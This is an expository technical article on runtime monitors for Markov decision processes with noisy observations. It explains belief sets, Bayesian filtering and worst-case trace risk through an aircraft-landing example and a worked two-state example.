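# Runtime monitors for partially observed Markov decision processes: tracking every belief consistent with what was observed

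## What the monitor sees and what it has to estimate

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a system while it is running. It receives a stream of observations from the system, usually sensor readings, and returns a verdict after each one. The verdict can be an alarm or a number for how much danger the system is in. Monitors that return a number often use a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings. They come from formal verification, the part of computer science that proves properties of systems from such models. Monitoring is hard when the system's sensors err at rates an engineer can measure, but other agents around it make decisions to which nobody can assign probabilities.

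In *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) give the example of an autonomous aircraft on its final approach, lined up with the runway and descending. A maintenance vehicle stands to one side of the runway and may be about to cross. A perception module, the software that turns camera images into positions, reports where the vehicle is, but some of its reports are wrong. The aircraft can land or go around, which means breaking off the approach and climbing away for another attempt. Suppose the module reports the vehicle on the right of the runway, then on the right again, then in the middle. The monitor has to estimate from these reports how risky it is to land now.

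The scenario originated in a challenge problem that Boeing supplied to Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Torfah, 2025) gives error rates for a toy version with three distance zones. When the vehicle is on the right and the aircraft is in the farthest zone, the module wrongly reports "middle" half of the time. That error rate falls to 1/3 in the next zone and 1/20 in the nearest. When the vehicle is in the middle, the module is right 3/4 of the time in the second zone and 49/50 of the time in the nearest. A report of "middle" is therefore much stronger evidence in the nearest zone than in the second. In the second zone, the module is a little over twice as likely to report "middle" for a vehicle in the middle as for one on the right, and in the nearest zone it is almost twenty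 times as likely.

### Why the check happens during operation

Formal verification usually relies on model checking, in which engineers test before deployment whether every run allowed by a model of the system satisfies a specification. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) contrasts this with monitoring, which follows only the execution under way. For the landing aircraft, an analysis made months earlier would correctly find that some runs end in a collision, because the driver may pull onto the runway at the last moment. That finding doesn't help decide whether to land this time. The decision depends on whether the current run is heading toward a collision, and only the readings from this approach provide evidence of that.

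Bollig adds that a choice left open in a model often reflects the modeller's ignorance rather than a real option in the system. The model may then contain executions that could never happen, so an offline verdict over all its executions can mislead. Offline work is still necessary, because someone has to build the model before the flight, and the monitor depends on the quality of that model.

A monitor has to estimate the state of the world when its inputs are faulty or too coarse. With perfect sensors, it could read off the state and look up how dangerous it is. Ferguson and Logan (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, mention messages from the Mars Science Laboratory that arrive out of order, and drones whose dropped telemetry causes spurious readings, so that engineers have to tune the monitors by hand. Even a sensor that works as designed can be too coarse. van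 der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, describe a car whose sensor recognises a dry road but gives the same reading, "icy", on an icy road and off the road altogether. In their small model, after the readings dry, icy, icy, the probability that the car has left the road is 13/22. This estimate comes from combining the readings with the model, since no single reading distinguishes an icy road from being off the road.

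The car model contains only chance, which makes it a hidden Markov model (HMM). The aircraft model includes a driver, and an engineer may not know how often drivers of maintenance vehicles ignore a wait signal while a plane is on approach. Junges and colleagues argue that when precise data of this kind is missing, the most accurate description leaves the choice open. If the engineer assumed a fifty-fifty chance instead, the monitor would return an exact-looking number with no indication that it rests on a guess. Leaving the choice open makes the result less precise, since the monitor can then only return an upper bound on the danger, but that bound holds for any driver behavior the model allows.

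Van der Maas and Junges point out that a monitor must also run within tight limits on time and memory, and that it needs validation because it is itself safety-critical. When a model has both chance and open choices, most of the difficulty is in staying within those limits.

### A model with chance and open choices

The standard model that has both is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. The version that Junges and colleagues use includes observations, and it consists of:

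- a finite set of states $S$, with an initial distribution $\iota$ that gives the probability of starting in each;
- a finite set of actions, of which every state allows at least one;
- transition probabilities $P(s,a)(s')$, the probability that the system goes from state $s$ to state $s'$ when action $a$ occurs;
- observation probabilities $\mathit{obs}(s)(z)$, the probability that the sensors report $z$ when the system is in state $s$.

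The model deliberately assigns no probabilities to actions, which leaves the driver's choices open. In the landing model, the actions determine whether the vehicle's driver notices the aircraft's progress and whether a wait signal reaches the vehicle, not how the aircraft moves.

A *path* is the sequence $s_0\,a_0\,s_1\,a_1 \dots s_n$ of states and actions that actually occurs in a run of the system, where every step has positive probability. A *trace* is the sequence $z_0\,z_1 \dots z_n$ of observations the monitor has received so far. The first observation comes from the initial state, so a path with $n$ actions produces $n+1$ observations. Because the sensors are noisy, one path can produce many different traces. Monitoring is difficult because many paths can also produce the same trace.

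Assigning probabilities to paths requires a *scheduler* (many papers call it a policy) to settle the open choices. A scheduler is a rule that takes the path so far and returns a probability distribution over the actions available at its last state. It may always pick the same action in the same state, choose at random, or pick differently depending on how the system got there. Its input is the hidden path, which the monitor never receives. This fits the application, because the driver can see where the vehicle is.

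Under a fixed scheduler $\sigma$, a path $\pi$ has an ordinary probability, the product of everything that had to happen along the way:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\sigma(\pi) \;=\; \iota(s_0)\,\prod_{i=0}^{n-1} \sigma(s_0 a_0 \dots s_i)(a_i)\cdot P(s_i,a_i)(s_{i+1}).$$

The last ingredient is a *state risk* $r$, which assigns every state a non-negative number for its danger. For the aircraft, the obvious choice is the probability of a crash within a given number of steps, which an engineer can compute from the model in advance. Those steps contain open choices too, so a cautious engineer would assume the worst about them as well. The definition also allows other measures, such as the expected time until the aircraft reaches the far end of the runway, which Junges and colleagues mention. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) use the probability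 of violating a safety specification, such as a minimum distance between aircraft and ground traffic, within $h$ steps. They note that one could also weight each violation by its impact, which is closer to what "risk" means in engineering.

Risk depends on the true positions of the aircraft and the vehicle, but the monitor has only the reported positions. In general, there is no way to redefine the risk function over reported positions without losing precision.

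### Joining the world and the sensor

Junges and colleagues build the MDP for the landing from two smaller models, which different people could supply.

The *world model* covers the aircraft and the vehicle. Each of its nine states pairs a vehicle position (right, middle or left) with a distance zone for the aircraft, and the model contains the open choices about the driver. The *sensor model* covers the perception module and is also an MDP, but its "actions" are the states of the world. The world's state determines which action the sensor model takes, so the sensor model has no open choices once that state is fixed.

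The combined process runs both in step. Its states are pairs $\langle u, s\rangle$ of a world state and a sensor state, and its actions are those of the world. The transition probabilities multiply:

$$P(\langle u,s\rangle, a)(\langle u',s'\rangle) \;=\; P_{\text{world}}(u,a)(u')\cdot P_{\text{sensor}}(s,u)(s').$$

The observation at $\langle u,s\rangle$ is what the sensor reports when the world is in state $u$ and the sensor is in state $s$. In the simplest version, the sensor has only one state, so the pair carries no more information than the world state. Additional sensor states make it possible to model sensors with memory. In one of the test problems that Junges and colleagues run, the sensor switches at random between two states, which could model a camera that fogs up and clears again.

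One step of the landing model shows how the world model and the sensor model combine. The vehicle starts on the right and the aircraft in the farthest zone. If the driver notices the aircraft's progress and no wait signal arrives, the aircraft comes one zone closer, and the vehicle either stays where it is or drives onto the runway, each with probability 1/2. Suppose the module then reports "middle". The vehicle could be on the runway with a correct report, which has probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, or still on the right with a wrong report, which has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The first factor in each product comes from the world model and the second from the sensor model. What the driver notices and whether the wait signal arrives can affect only the first factor.

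### The monitoring problem

Fix a scheduler for a moment. The probability that a path $\pi$ produces a trace $\tau$ is the product of the observation probabilities along it, $\Pr(\tau\mid\pi)=\prod_i \mathit{obs}(s_i)(z_i)$. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives the probability of each path once the trace is in:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\sigma(\pi\mid\tau) \;=\; \frac{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi)\cdot\Pr_\sigma(\pi)}{\sum_{\pi'}\Pr(\tau\mid\pi')\cdot\Pr_\sigma(\pi')}.$$

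The danger ahead depends only on the last state of a path, so we can add up these probabilities over all paths that end in the same state. This gives a distribution over the current hidden state, called a *belief*. Averaging the state risk over that belief gives the expected state risk under this one scheduler.

But the monitor has no way of telling which scheduler is the true one, and different schedulers generally lead to different beliefs from the same trace. Junges and colleagues resolve this by assuming the worst. The *trace risk* is the largest expected state risk that any scheduler can produce:

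$$R(\tau) \;=\; \sup_{\sigma}\;\sum_{\pi}\Pr\nolimits_\sigma(\pi\mid\tau)\cdot r(\text{last state of }\pi).$$

The *monitoring problem* is then to decide, given the MDP, the state risk, a trace $\tau$ and a threshold $\lambda$, whether $R(\tau) > \lambda$. Where to set $\lambda$ and what the aircraft should do when $R(\tau)$ exceeds it are separate design decisions.

The supremum in the definition is a maximum, so some scheduler always attains the worst case. If the trace could not have occurred under a given scheduler, Bayes' rule gives zero over zero. Junges and colleagues set that quotient to zero, so such a scheduler contributes no risk. For $\lambda = 0$, the probabilities don't affect the answer, which depends only on whether the readings are compatible with any risky state.

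The formula as written does not give an algorithm, because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the length of the trace and there are infinitely many schedulers. The monitor also has to answer quickly after every new reading, so most of the theory is about how to compute the set of possible beliefs or avoid having to compute it.

Monitoring uses past observations only to estimate the system's current state, and the state risk then describes what could happen from there. The neighbouring field of diagnosis instead deals with whether a fault has already occurred.

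### Watching is different from planning

An MDP with observations looks like a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the textbook model for a robot that acts on noisy readings. The mathematics overlaps, and both fields use beliefs, but the monitoring problem is different because something other than the monitor makes the choices.

A planner for a POMDP chooses the actions itself, using only the readings, and has a record of every action it took. Its history therefore determines a single belief, and its task is to find a good rule for what to do next. A monitor neither chooses the actions nor has a record of them, and the agent that chose them could see the hidden state. In the formula for trace risk, which takes a maximum over schedulers, each scheduler is a hypothesis about what the agent may already have done, not a plan to carry out.

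Two related techniques fall on the planner's side of this distinction. *Shielding* works out in advance which actions keep a system safe and blocks the rest. When the state is hidden, this again requires schedulers that rely only on the readings, as Junges and colleagues note. The other technique gives the monitor a little control by letting it choose which sensors to query, so that it can reduce its uncertainty about safety over the next $k$ steps. *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2026) takes this approach on the grounds that a monitor that passively receives intermittent data soon becomes very uncertain, and its forecasts overly conservative. However, the environment in that work is an HMM, so the only open choices are the monitor's sensor queries.

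Monitoring is a special case of verifying partially observable stochastic games, in which several players act on different information. In 2021, Junges and colleagues found no automatic techniques for models that general, which is a good reason to study the monitoring problem separately.

### A two-state example

The landing model is awkward to work through by hand. A much smaller system with the same ingredients has two hidden states, A and B, and starts in A.

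| Hidden state | State risk | Probability that the light is on | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (safe) | 0 | 1/4 | "stay": remain in A; "move": A or B, with probability 1/2 each |
| B (dangerous) | 1 | 3/4 | remain in B |

While the system is in A, an agent that the monitor can't see picks "stay" or "move". Nothing is known about how the agent picks. Once the system reaches B, it never leaves. The monitor's only input is the light, and the trace so far is off, on, on.

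The first reading, off, comes from the starting state A. The agent then makes a choice, the system takes a step, and the light is on. If the system is still in A, the agent makes a second choice. After the second step, the light is on again. Since the system can't return from B, only three sequences of hidden states are possible: A, A, A; A, A, B; and A, B, B. Given the second sequence, the light shows off, on, on with probability 3/4 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 9/64, whatever the agent does. But the probability of the sequence itself depends on the agent's choices. It is zero if the agent always stays, 1/4 if the agent always moves, and different from both if the agent tosses a coin or moves only at the second opportunity.

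The light can be on in A as well as in B, so seeing it on doesn't prove that the system is in B. Bollig describes monitors that return "true" or "false" only when the observations settle the answer, and "?" otherwise. If such a monitor checked whether the system avoids B forever, it would return "?" after every possible trace. A numerical estimate can be more informative, since the light is three times as likely to be on in B as in A. Because the state risk is 0 in A and 1 in B, the expected state risk under any one scheduler is the probability that the system is now in B. The trace risk after off, on, on is the highest value of that probability over every way the agent might have behaved.

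## Two simpler cases: a set of possible states and a single belief

The monitoring problem is much easier when the model has only open choices or only chance. In either case, the monitor can keep a compact summary of the past and update it with each reading, without storing the readings. Engineers call this *filtering*.

### Open choices without probabilities

Take a model with no probabilities at all. Each action leads to exactly one next state, and each state produces exactly one reading, although several states may produce the same one. The monitor has no basis for calling one state likelier than another, so it keeps the set $E(\tau)$ of all states the system could be in after the trace $\tau$. It begins with the initial states that could have produced the first reading. When a new reading $z$ arrives, it follows every transition out of the current set and keeps the states that could have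 produced $z$:

$$E(\tau z)=\{\,s' \;:\; \mathit{obs}(s')(z)>0 \text{ and } P(s,a)(s')>0 \text{ for some } s\in E(\tau) \text{ and some action } a\,\}.$$

An update processes each transition at most once, so it takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the model, however long the trace is. Storing the set takes one mark per state. The number of paths compatible with the trace may grow exponentially, but all paths that end in the same state share one entry in the set.

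*Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* proves that the trace risk is then the largest state risk in the set, $R(\tau)=\max_{s\in E(\tau)} r(s)$. For every state in the set, some sequence of choices leads there and produces the trace. A scheduler that makes those choices ends in that state with certainty, so the trace risk is at least that state's risk. The trace risk can't exceed the maximum, because an expected state risk is an average of risks in the set.

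An engineer can also apply the method to a probabilistic model by ignoring the probabilities and treating every outcome with positive probability as possible. Junges and colleagues do this for the landing aircraft with the readings "right", "middle", "left". After "right" there is one possible state. After "middle" the aircraft is in the second zone, and the vehicle is either still on the right or on the runway. After "left" there are four possibilities: the vehicle is in the middle or on the left, and the aircraft is in the second zone or the nearest. In one of them, the vehicle is on the runway just ahead of the landing aircraft, and the monitor has to report that state's risk.

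In the two-state example, the first reading, off, leaves only A. After the first "on" the set is {A, B}, because the agent may have moved and the light can be on in either state. After the second "on" the set is still {A, B}, so the verdict is a risk of 1. If the light had stayed off throughout, the set and the verdict would have been the same, because the light can also be off in either state. From the second reading onward, the readings therefore don't affect this monitor's verdict.

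### Probabilities without open choices

If the model has chance but no open choices, it is an HMM. It has only one scheduler, so each trace determines one belief. The monitor can compute the new belief from the old one because, in an HMM, the next state depends only on the current state, and a reading depends only on the state that produced it.

Let $b$ be the belief after the trace $\tau$, and let $P(s)(s')$ be the probability of going from $s$ to $s'$. Before the next reading arrives, the monitor predicts where the system will be:

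$$\hat b(s')=\sum_s b(s)\,P(s)(s').$$

When the reading $z$ arrives, the monitor multiplies each predicted probability by the likelihood of $z$ in that state. The resulting weights no longer sum to one, so it divides each by their total:

$$b'(s')=\frac{\hat b(s')\cdot \mathit{obs}(s')(z)}{\sum_{s''}\hat b(s'')\cdot \mathit{obs}(s'')(z)}.$$

This is Bayes' rule with the prediction as the prior. The denominator is the probability of seeing $z$ next, given the trace so far. The first reading needs no prediction step, so the monitor weights the initial distribution directly. The recursion is called the *forward algorithm*. With $N$ states it takes about $N^2$ multiplications per reading, and it gives the same result as summing over all paths.

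The two-state example becomes an HMM if we assume the agent always moves, so that A leads to A or B with equal probability.

| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after "off" | 1 | 0 |
| Predict | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weight by "on" | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 |
| Normalise (divide by 1/2) | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Predict | 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 | 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 7/8 |
| Weight by "on" | 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32 | 7/8 × 3/4 = 21/32 |
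| Normalise (divide by 22/32) | 1/22 | 21/22 |

The expected state risk after off, on, on is therefore 21/22, or about 0.95. If the light had stayed off, the same calculation would give 1/4 after the second reading and 5/14, or about 0.36, after the third, so the risk now depends heavily on the light.

### Filling gaps in program runs

Monitoring with beliefs entered runtime verification around 2010. Wilcox's MIT master's thesis, *Runtime Verification for Stochastic Systems* (2010), started with cars, whose parts wear out and whose internal state is too expensive to measure completely. A safety requirement for a car often concerns a sequence of events, so the monitor must track both the car's present condition and how far the requirement has progressed. Wilcox translated the requirement into an automaton, a small machine that changes state with each event, and applied the belief update to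 pairs of a physical state and an automaton state. These requirements could refer to the hidden states themselves, whereas earlier HMM-based monitors by Sistla and Srinivas checked only properties of the observations.

A year later, *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) applied the same mathematics to a different problem. Monitoring slows a program down, so engineers sometimes pause it, which leaves gaps in the trace. Suppose the rule is that every event *a* must eventually be followed by a *c*, and the monitor has recorded *a b c a b c*. The record satisfies the rule, but an unrecorded *a* at the end would break it. Stoller and colleagues wanted to find the probability that the actual run satisfied the rule.

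The method pairs an HMM of the program with an automaton for the rule. A recorded event determines the automaton's next state. During a gap, the monitor predicts the state probabilities but has no reading to reweight them with, and the automaton moves at random, using the probabilities the HMM gives to each event. In the two-state example, losing the final reading would leave the probability of B at the predicted 7/8. If the length of a gap is unknown, the algorithm averages over the possible lengths.

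They tested the method on a simulated Mars rover, where every command had to end in success without a failure in between. A simulator produced 200 runs of 200 commands each, and about half of the runs broke the rule. Simulated sampling then removed 47% of the events. They set the structure of a six-state HMM by hand, learned its probabilities from half of the runs and used the rest for testing. They grouped the test runs by estimated probability and compared each group's average estimate with the fraction that satisfied the rule. The average difference was 0.0205, against 0.3135 for a monitor that ignored the gaps.

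That is a good result, but the conditions were helpful. Every gap was known to be one event long, and the researchers used the complete trace to decide which command each gap belonged to, which a real monitor couldn't do.

In *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026) extend the idea to protocols that no finite set of states can represent. In their example, a rover expects a message from Earth every 30 minutes. While the rover is acting autonomously, the message is a routine ping with probability 0.9, and otherwise an order to stop or change speed. If a message goes missing, the rover therefore assigns probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that it should carry on as before. People on Earth choose which message to send, though, so the 0.9 summarizes their usual choices.

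### Particles instead of exact probabilities

The forward algorithm takes less computation than enumerating paths, but it can still take a lot compared with the program it monitors. Kalajdzic, Bartocci and colleagues report in *Runtime Verification with Particle Filtering* (2013) that its overhead was often more than ten times that of monitoring the events themselves. Handling gaps was particularly slow. An earlier remedy was to compute the beliefs in advance, merge those that were nearly equal and store them in a table, which was fast but large.

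A *particle filter* replaces the exact belief with a set of samples, called particles, each in one state. For each reading, the algorithm moves every particle to a random next state, weights it by the likelihood of the reading, and draws a new set in which heavy particles tend to appear several times and light ones tend to disappear. A state's share of the total weight approximates its probability. This basic form worked badly on learned HMMs, because an unlikely transition was often the only good explanation for a reading and few particles took it. Kalajdzic and colleagues therefore let the new reading influence where the particles move. They also added "peeks", which quickly check part of the program's state after a gap, such as whether a thread holds a lock.

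Their test program had five threads that shared 100 objects under a locking rule. With a five-state HMM and 150 particles, the filter used 3,380 bytes, while the table used 361,240 bytes and the exact algorithm used 480. They then chose a number of particles that made the filter about twice as fast as the exact algorithm and compared accuracy at 100 consecutive points of a trace. With gaps of two events, the summed error was 18.3 for the particle filter and 27.1 for the exact algorithm.

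An approximation would not normally beat the exact calculation when both use the HMM that generated the trace. The scoring method probably explains the result. It added up the distances between the estimated probability of a state and the truth, 0 or 1, which rewards overconfidence. If a state has probability 0.7, a monitor that reports 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42, while one that reports 1 has an expected error of only 0.3. Kalajdzic and colleagues instead attribute the advantage to a limited number of particles concentrating in the most probable states, whereas the exact algorithm spreads its estimate. That spread is useful in a safety monitor, since the dangerous state may be an improbable one. With 100 independent samples, a state of probability 1/1000 gets no particle about nine times out of ten. The accuracy test doesn't address this problem, because it measured the state in which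 a thread holds the lock. The program reached the error state too rarely for a useful comparison.

### Prevent and the most likely path

*Prevent* (Babaee, Gurfinkel and Fischmeister, 2018) learns an HMM from sample runs. For each combination of hidden state, automaton state and last event, it computes the probability that the run will satisfy or violate a property within a set number of steps. It stores these probabilities in a table, which serves as a state risk. During operation, the monitor only has to estimate the current state and look up the probability.

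Prevent estimates the state with the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the single most likely path through the HMM. The update resembles the forward algorithm, but where several paths lead into the same state, it keeps the largest weight instead of adding them up. The monitor then assumes that the system is in the last state of the most likely path. In the two-state example with an agent that always moves, the most likely path after off, on, on is A, B, B, and the monitor reports a risk of 1, which is close to the correct value of 21/22. After off, off, off, the most likely path is A, A, A, and the monitor reports a risk of 0, although the correct value is 5/14.

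The reason for accepting this loss was speed. *Predictive Runtime Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee, 2019), a doctoral thesis that develops Prevent further, describes both options and estimates that the full distribution takes far more computation, but the estimate is for an algorithm that reprocesses the entire trace once for each state. The forward update needs only the previous belief, so the saving is smaller than estimated.

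Babaee and colleagues tested Prevent on recordings from the flight controller of a six-rotor drone, in which a competing process used up processor time and caused message errors. About 45 events before one such error, the monitor estimated a 15% probability of an error within the next 50 events. At other points its output fell to zero because its estimate of the hidden state was wrong. The trace contained three "receive message" calls in a row, a pattern absent from the training data, and the monitor could not match it to any state. An operator could not have distinguished that zero from a correct one.

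Their other test shows more about open choices. It used the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle about processes that compete for resources, in which philosophers sit around a table and each needs two forks to eat. The researchers trained one model on the ordinary program and another on a version in which the monitored philosopher's neighbours kept their first fork until they could eat. Given the same trace, the second model assigned lower probabilities to the philosopher eating, and so produced more false warnings of starvation. Babaee and colleagues point out that the learned probabilities depend on how the other philosophers behaved during training.

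### When chance and choice occur together

If an engineer erases the probabilities of a mixed model, state-set tracking never reports too little risk, but it can report far too much. After off, off, off in the two-state example, the verdict is 1, although no behaviour of the agent can make the probability of B higher than 5/14. The method ignores the difference between a rare sensor error and a common one, which is most of what the engineer knows about the landing aircraft's camera.

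A single belief retains that knowledge but requires an assumption about how the agent behaves. After off, on, on, the probability of B is 21/22 if the agent always moves, 5/6 if it tosses a fair coin each time, and 0 if it always stays. With an alarm threshold of 0.9, a monitor that assumes a coin toss would not raise an alarm, even if the agent always moved and the probability was therefore above the threshold. Learning the agent's action probabilities from past runs doesn't remove the assumption, because the agent may behave differently this time. Replacing each learned number with an interval, as Skurka and colleagues do, doesn't help if the new behaviour falls outside the intervals.

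Estimates based on particles or most likely paths have the same weakness, and they add approximation errors of their own. More particles bring the estimate closer to the exact belief for the assumed agent, but the real agent may behave differently. A monitor that uses the probabilities without assuming how the agent behaves has to account for a set of beliefs.

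## The set of beliefs, its update and its projection

The *belief set* $\mathcal{B}(\tau)$ contains every belief that is correct for the observed trace $\tau$ under some scheduler. The monitor can build this set one observation at a time, much as the forward algorithm builds a single belief, so it doesn't have to enumerate the infinitely many schedulers.

### One belief, many successors

The first reading arrives before the agent has chosen anything, so all schedulers agree on the first belief and the set has one member.

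Now suppose that $b$ is a belief in $\mathcal{B}(\tau)$ and a new reading $z$ arrives. The agent acted in between, and the monitor doesn't know how. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* therefore considers every possible *one-step rule* $\varsigma$, which gives a probability $\varsigma(s)(a)$ to each action $a$ available in each state $s$. Every such rule produces a new belief by Bayes' rule:

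$$b'(s')=\frac{\mathit{obs}(s')(z)\,\sum_{s}\sum_{a} b(s)\,\varsigma(s)(a)\,P(s,a)(s')}{\sum_{s''}\mathit{obs}(s'')(z)\,\sum_{s}\sum_{a} b(s)\,\varsigma(s)(a)\,P(s,a)(s'')}.$$

The new set $\mathcal{B}(\tau z)$ contains the result for every old belief $b$ and every one-step rule $\varsigma$.

In the numerator, $b(s)$ is the probability that the system was in $s$ before the step, $\varsigma(s)(a)$ is the probability that the agent then chose $a$, and $P(s,a)(s')$ is the probability that this choice led to $s'$. The sum adds the probabilities of all the ways of arriving in $s'$, and the factor in front is the probability of the new reading in $s'$. The denominator is again the probability of the new reading, now under the rule $\varsigma$. If every state has only one action, there is only one rule and the formula is the forward algorithm. If the model has no probabilities and a single initial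 state, the beliefs with all their weight on one state correspond exactly to the possible states in $E(\tau)$.

A one-step rule can prescribe different actions in different hidden states, because the agent can see the state. In the landing model, suppose the readings so far are "right" and "middle", and the driver noticed the aircraft's progress and received no wait signal. The vehicle is then still on the right with probability 4/13 and on the runway with probability 9/13. Next the module reports "left". Junges and colleagues calculate two of the many possible successor beliefs. If the driver again notices the aircraft, whether from the right or from the runway, the probability that the vehicle has reached the left side with the aircraft in the nearest zone is about 0.999. If the driver notices the aircraft from the runway but not from the right, that probability falls to 0.9712, and the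 probability that the vehicle is on the runway with the aircraft still in the second zone is 0.0287.

Both beliefs assign a probability of only 0.0001 to the worst state, in which the vehicle is on the runway just ahead of the landing aircraft. The monitor that ignored probabilities had to report the full risk of that state after the same three readings.

### Why this set gives the trace risk

The trace risk is a supremum over all schedulers, including those that remember the entire hidden path. A one-step rule uses only the current state. It is therefore not obvious that the recursive construction catches everything, but Junges and colleagues prove that it does:

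$$R(\tau)=\sup_{b\in\mathcal{B}(\tau)}\;\sum_{s} b(s)\,r(s).$$

The proof matches beliefs with schedulers in both directions.

To get from a belief in the set to a scheduler, take the sequence of one-step rules that produced the belief. These rules form a scheduler that counts steps and applies the corresponding rule at each one. Checking one reading at a time shows that Bayes' rule gives the same belief under this scheduler. The expected state risk is also the same, because it depends only on the belief.

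Going from a scheduler to a belief means getting rid of the scheduler's memory. Take any scheduler $\sigma$ and let $b$ be its belief after $\tau$. For each state $s$ with positive probability, average what $\sigma$ does after all the paths that end in $s$, and weight each path by its probability given the trace:

$$\varsigma(s)(a)=\frac{1}{b(s)}\sum_{\pi\text{ ending in }s}\Pr\nolimits_\sigma(\pi\mid\tau)\,\sigma(\pi)(a).$$

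In the remaining states, any choice works. Updating $b$ with this rule gives the belief that $\sigma$ leads to after the next reading, because the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the reading depends only on the next state. Earlier events on the path can therefore affect the next belief only through the action, and the average already includes that effect.

The two-state example illustrates the averaging. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at the start and then either always stays or always moves. After the observations "off" and then "on", A and B each have probability 1/2. Of the 1/2 for A, 1/3 comes from an agent that stays and 1/6 from an agent that tried to move but remained in A by chance. Given that the agent is in A, it therefore moves next with probability 1/3. If the monitor uses that number without tracking the coin toss, it computes a probability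 of 21/26 for B after the second "on", the same result as adding up the full paths under the original coin-tossing scheduler.

A closely related theorem in planning theory is that every policy with memory can be replaced by one that depends only on the current state and the time, without changing the probability of any state-action pair at any step. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) takes this theorem from a textbook by Puterman and extends it to agents whose actions take effect only after a delay. The theorem averages over all paths, whereas the monitor has to average over paths given the trace. If the agent's choice depends on where it was earlier and the readings contain evidence about that, two traces may require different averages for the same state at the same time. The replacement scheduler is therefore only guaranteed to match the original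 on one trace, which is enough here because the monitor has received only one.

### A linear step and a division

The update formula multiplies $b(s)$ by $\varsigma(s)(a)$, and across the whole belief set both factors vary. That makes the set awkward to describe directly. It becomes much simpler if a single number replaces the product:

$$w(s,a)=b(s)\,\varsigma(s)(a).$$

This is the probability that the system was in $s$ and the agent chose $a$. The numbers $w(s,a)$ have to be non-negative, and adding them up over the actions in each state has to give a belief in the old set. They need not satisfy anything else, since dividing $w(s,a)$ by $b(s)$ always recovers a valid one-step rule. The update now has two parts. The first computes unnormalised weights for the next states,

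$$u(s')=\mathit{obs}(s')(z)\sum_{s,a}w(s,a)\,P(s,a)(s'),$$

and the second rescales them to sum to one:

$$b'(s')=\frac{u(s')}{\sum_{s''}u(s'')}.$$

The first part is linear in $w$. The second is the *projection*.

*From Coalgebraic Determinization to Belief Construction for Partial Observability* (2026) similarly divides belief construction into two steps, using a general mathematical theory of systems with states. An ordinary step first turns distributions over states into the states of a new system. A separate step then splits the resulting belief into one conditional belief for each possible observation. A monitor needs only the conditional belief for the observation it has received.

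Both parts of the update preserve convexity. A set of beliefs is *convex* if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. The first belief set is convex because it has only one member. Suppose the current set is convex, and take two permissible choices of $w$. Each corresponds to a belief in the set, and their mixture corresponds to a mixture of those two beliefs, which also belongs to the set. So the permissible $w$ form a convex set. A linear map turns mixtures into mixtures in the same proportions, so the possible weights $u$ also form a convex set.

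The projection needs a separate argument because it isn't linear: doubling all the weights leaves the belief unchanged. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be two sets of weights with positive totals $t_1$ and $t_2$, and let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be their projections. Mixing the weights in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ and then projecting gives

$$\mu\,b_1+(1-\mu)\,b_2,\qquad \mu=\frac{\lambda t_1}{\lambda t_1+(1-\lambda)t_2}.$$

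The result is still a mixture of $b_1$ and $b_2$, but its proportions shift towards the belief whose $u_i$ has the larger total. As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, so does $\mu$, taking every value in between, so the projection maps the line segment between $u_1$ and $u_2$ onto the whole segment between $b_1$ and $b_2$. *Convex sets*, a set of University of Michigan lecture slides, gives the same fact in terms of conditional probability: a convex set of joint distributions yields a convex set of conditional distributions.

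In the two-state example, the system is in A after the first reading, off. The agent makes a choice and the light comes on.

| Agent's choice in A | Weight of A | Weight of B | Total | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| move | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| even mixture of both | 3/16 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 1/2 |

The weights in the last row are the averages of those above, but the probability of B is 1/2 and not the midpoint 3/8. The light is twice as likely to come on after "move" as after "stay", so seeing it on is evidence that the agent moved. The coin's even odds become 2/3 for "move" and 1/3 for "stay", and 2/3 × 3/4 is 1/2. An agent that moves with probability $p$ gives B the probability

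$$\frac{3p}{2(1+p)}.$$

This rises continuously from 0 at $p=0$ to 3/4 at $p=1$, passing through 3/8 at $p=1/3$. The belief set after observing off and then on is therefore the whole interval from 0 to 3/4, where each number is a probability of B.

The projection discards the totals. A total measures how likely the new reading was under a scheduler, and later beliefs don't depend on it, since multiplying all the weights by a constant scales all later weights by the same constant. A scheduler under which the readings were very unlikely therefore counts as much as one under which they were almost certain. Halpern (2009) describes this kind of update, which conditions each probability measure in a set separately, as the "obvious" approach that people usually take for granted, and asks what justifies it. The update is correct for the trace risk as Junges and colleagues define it, because they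 take the supremum of the conditional risk over schedulers, but this doesn't settle whether the trace risk is the right quantity to compute.

### Why a finite list of vertices is enough

The interval from 0 to 3/4 contains infinitely many beliefs, but its two endpoints describe it completely. A *vertex* of the belief set is a belief in the set that is not a mixture of the set's other beliefs. With three states, beliefs are points in a triangle, and a belief set can be a polygon whose corners are the vertices. In a small model from Junges and colleagues, a trace leads to six beliefs over three states. Five of them are vertices, and the sixth is a mixture of the others.

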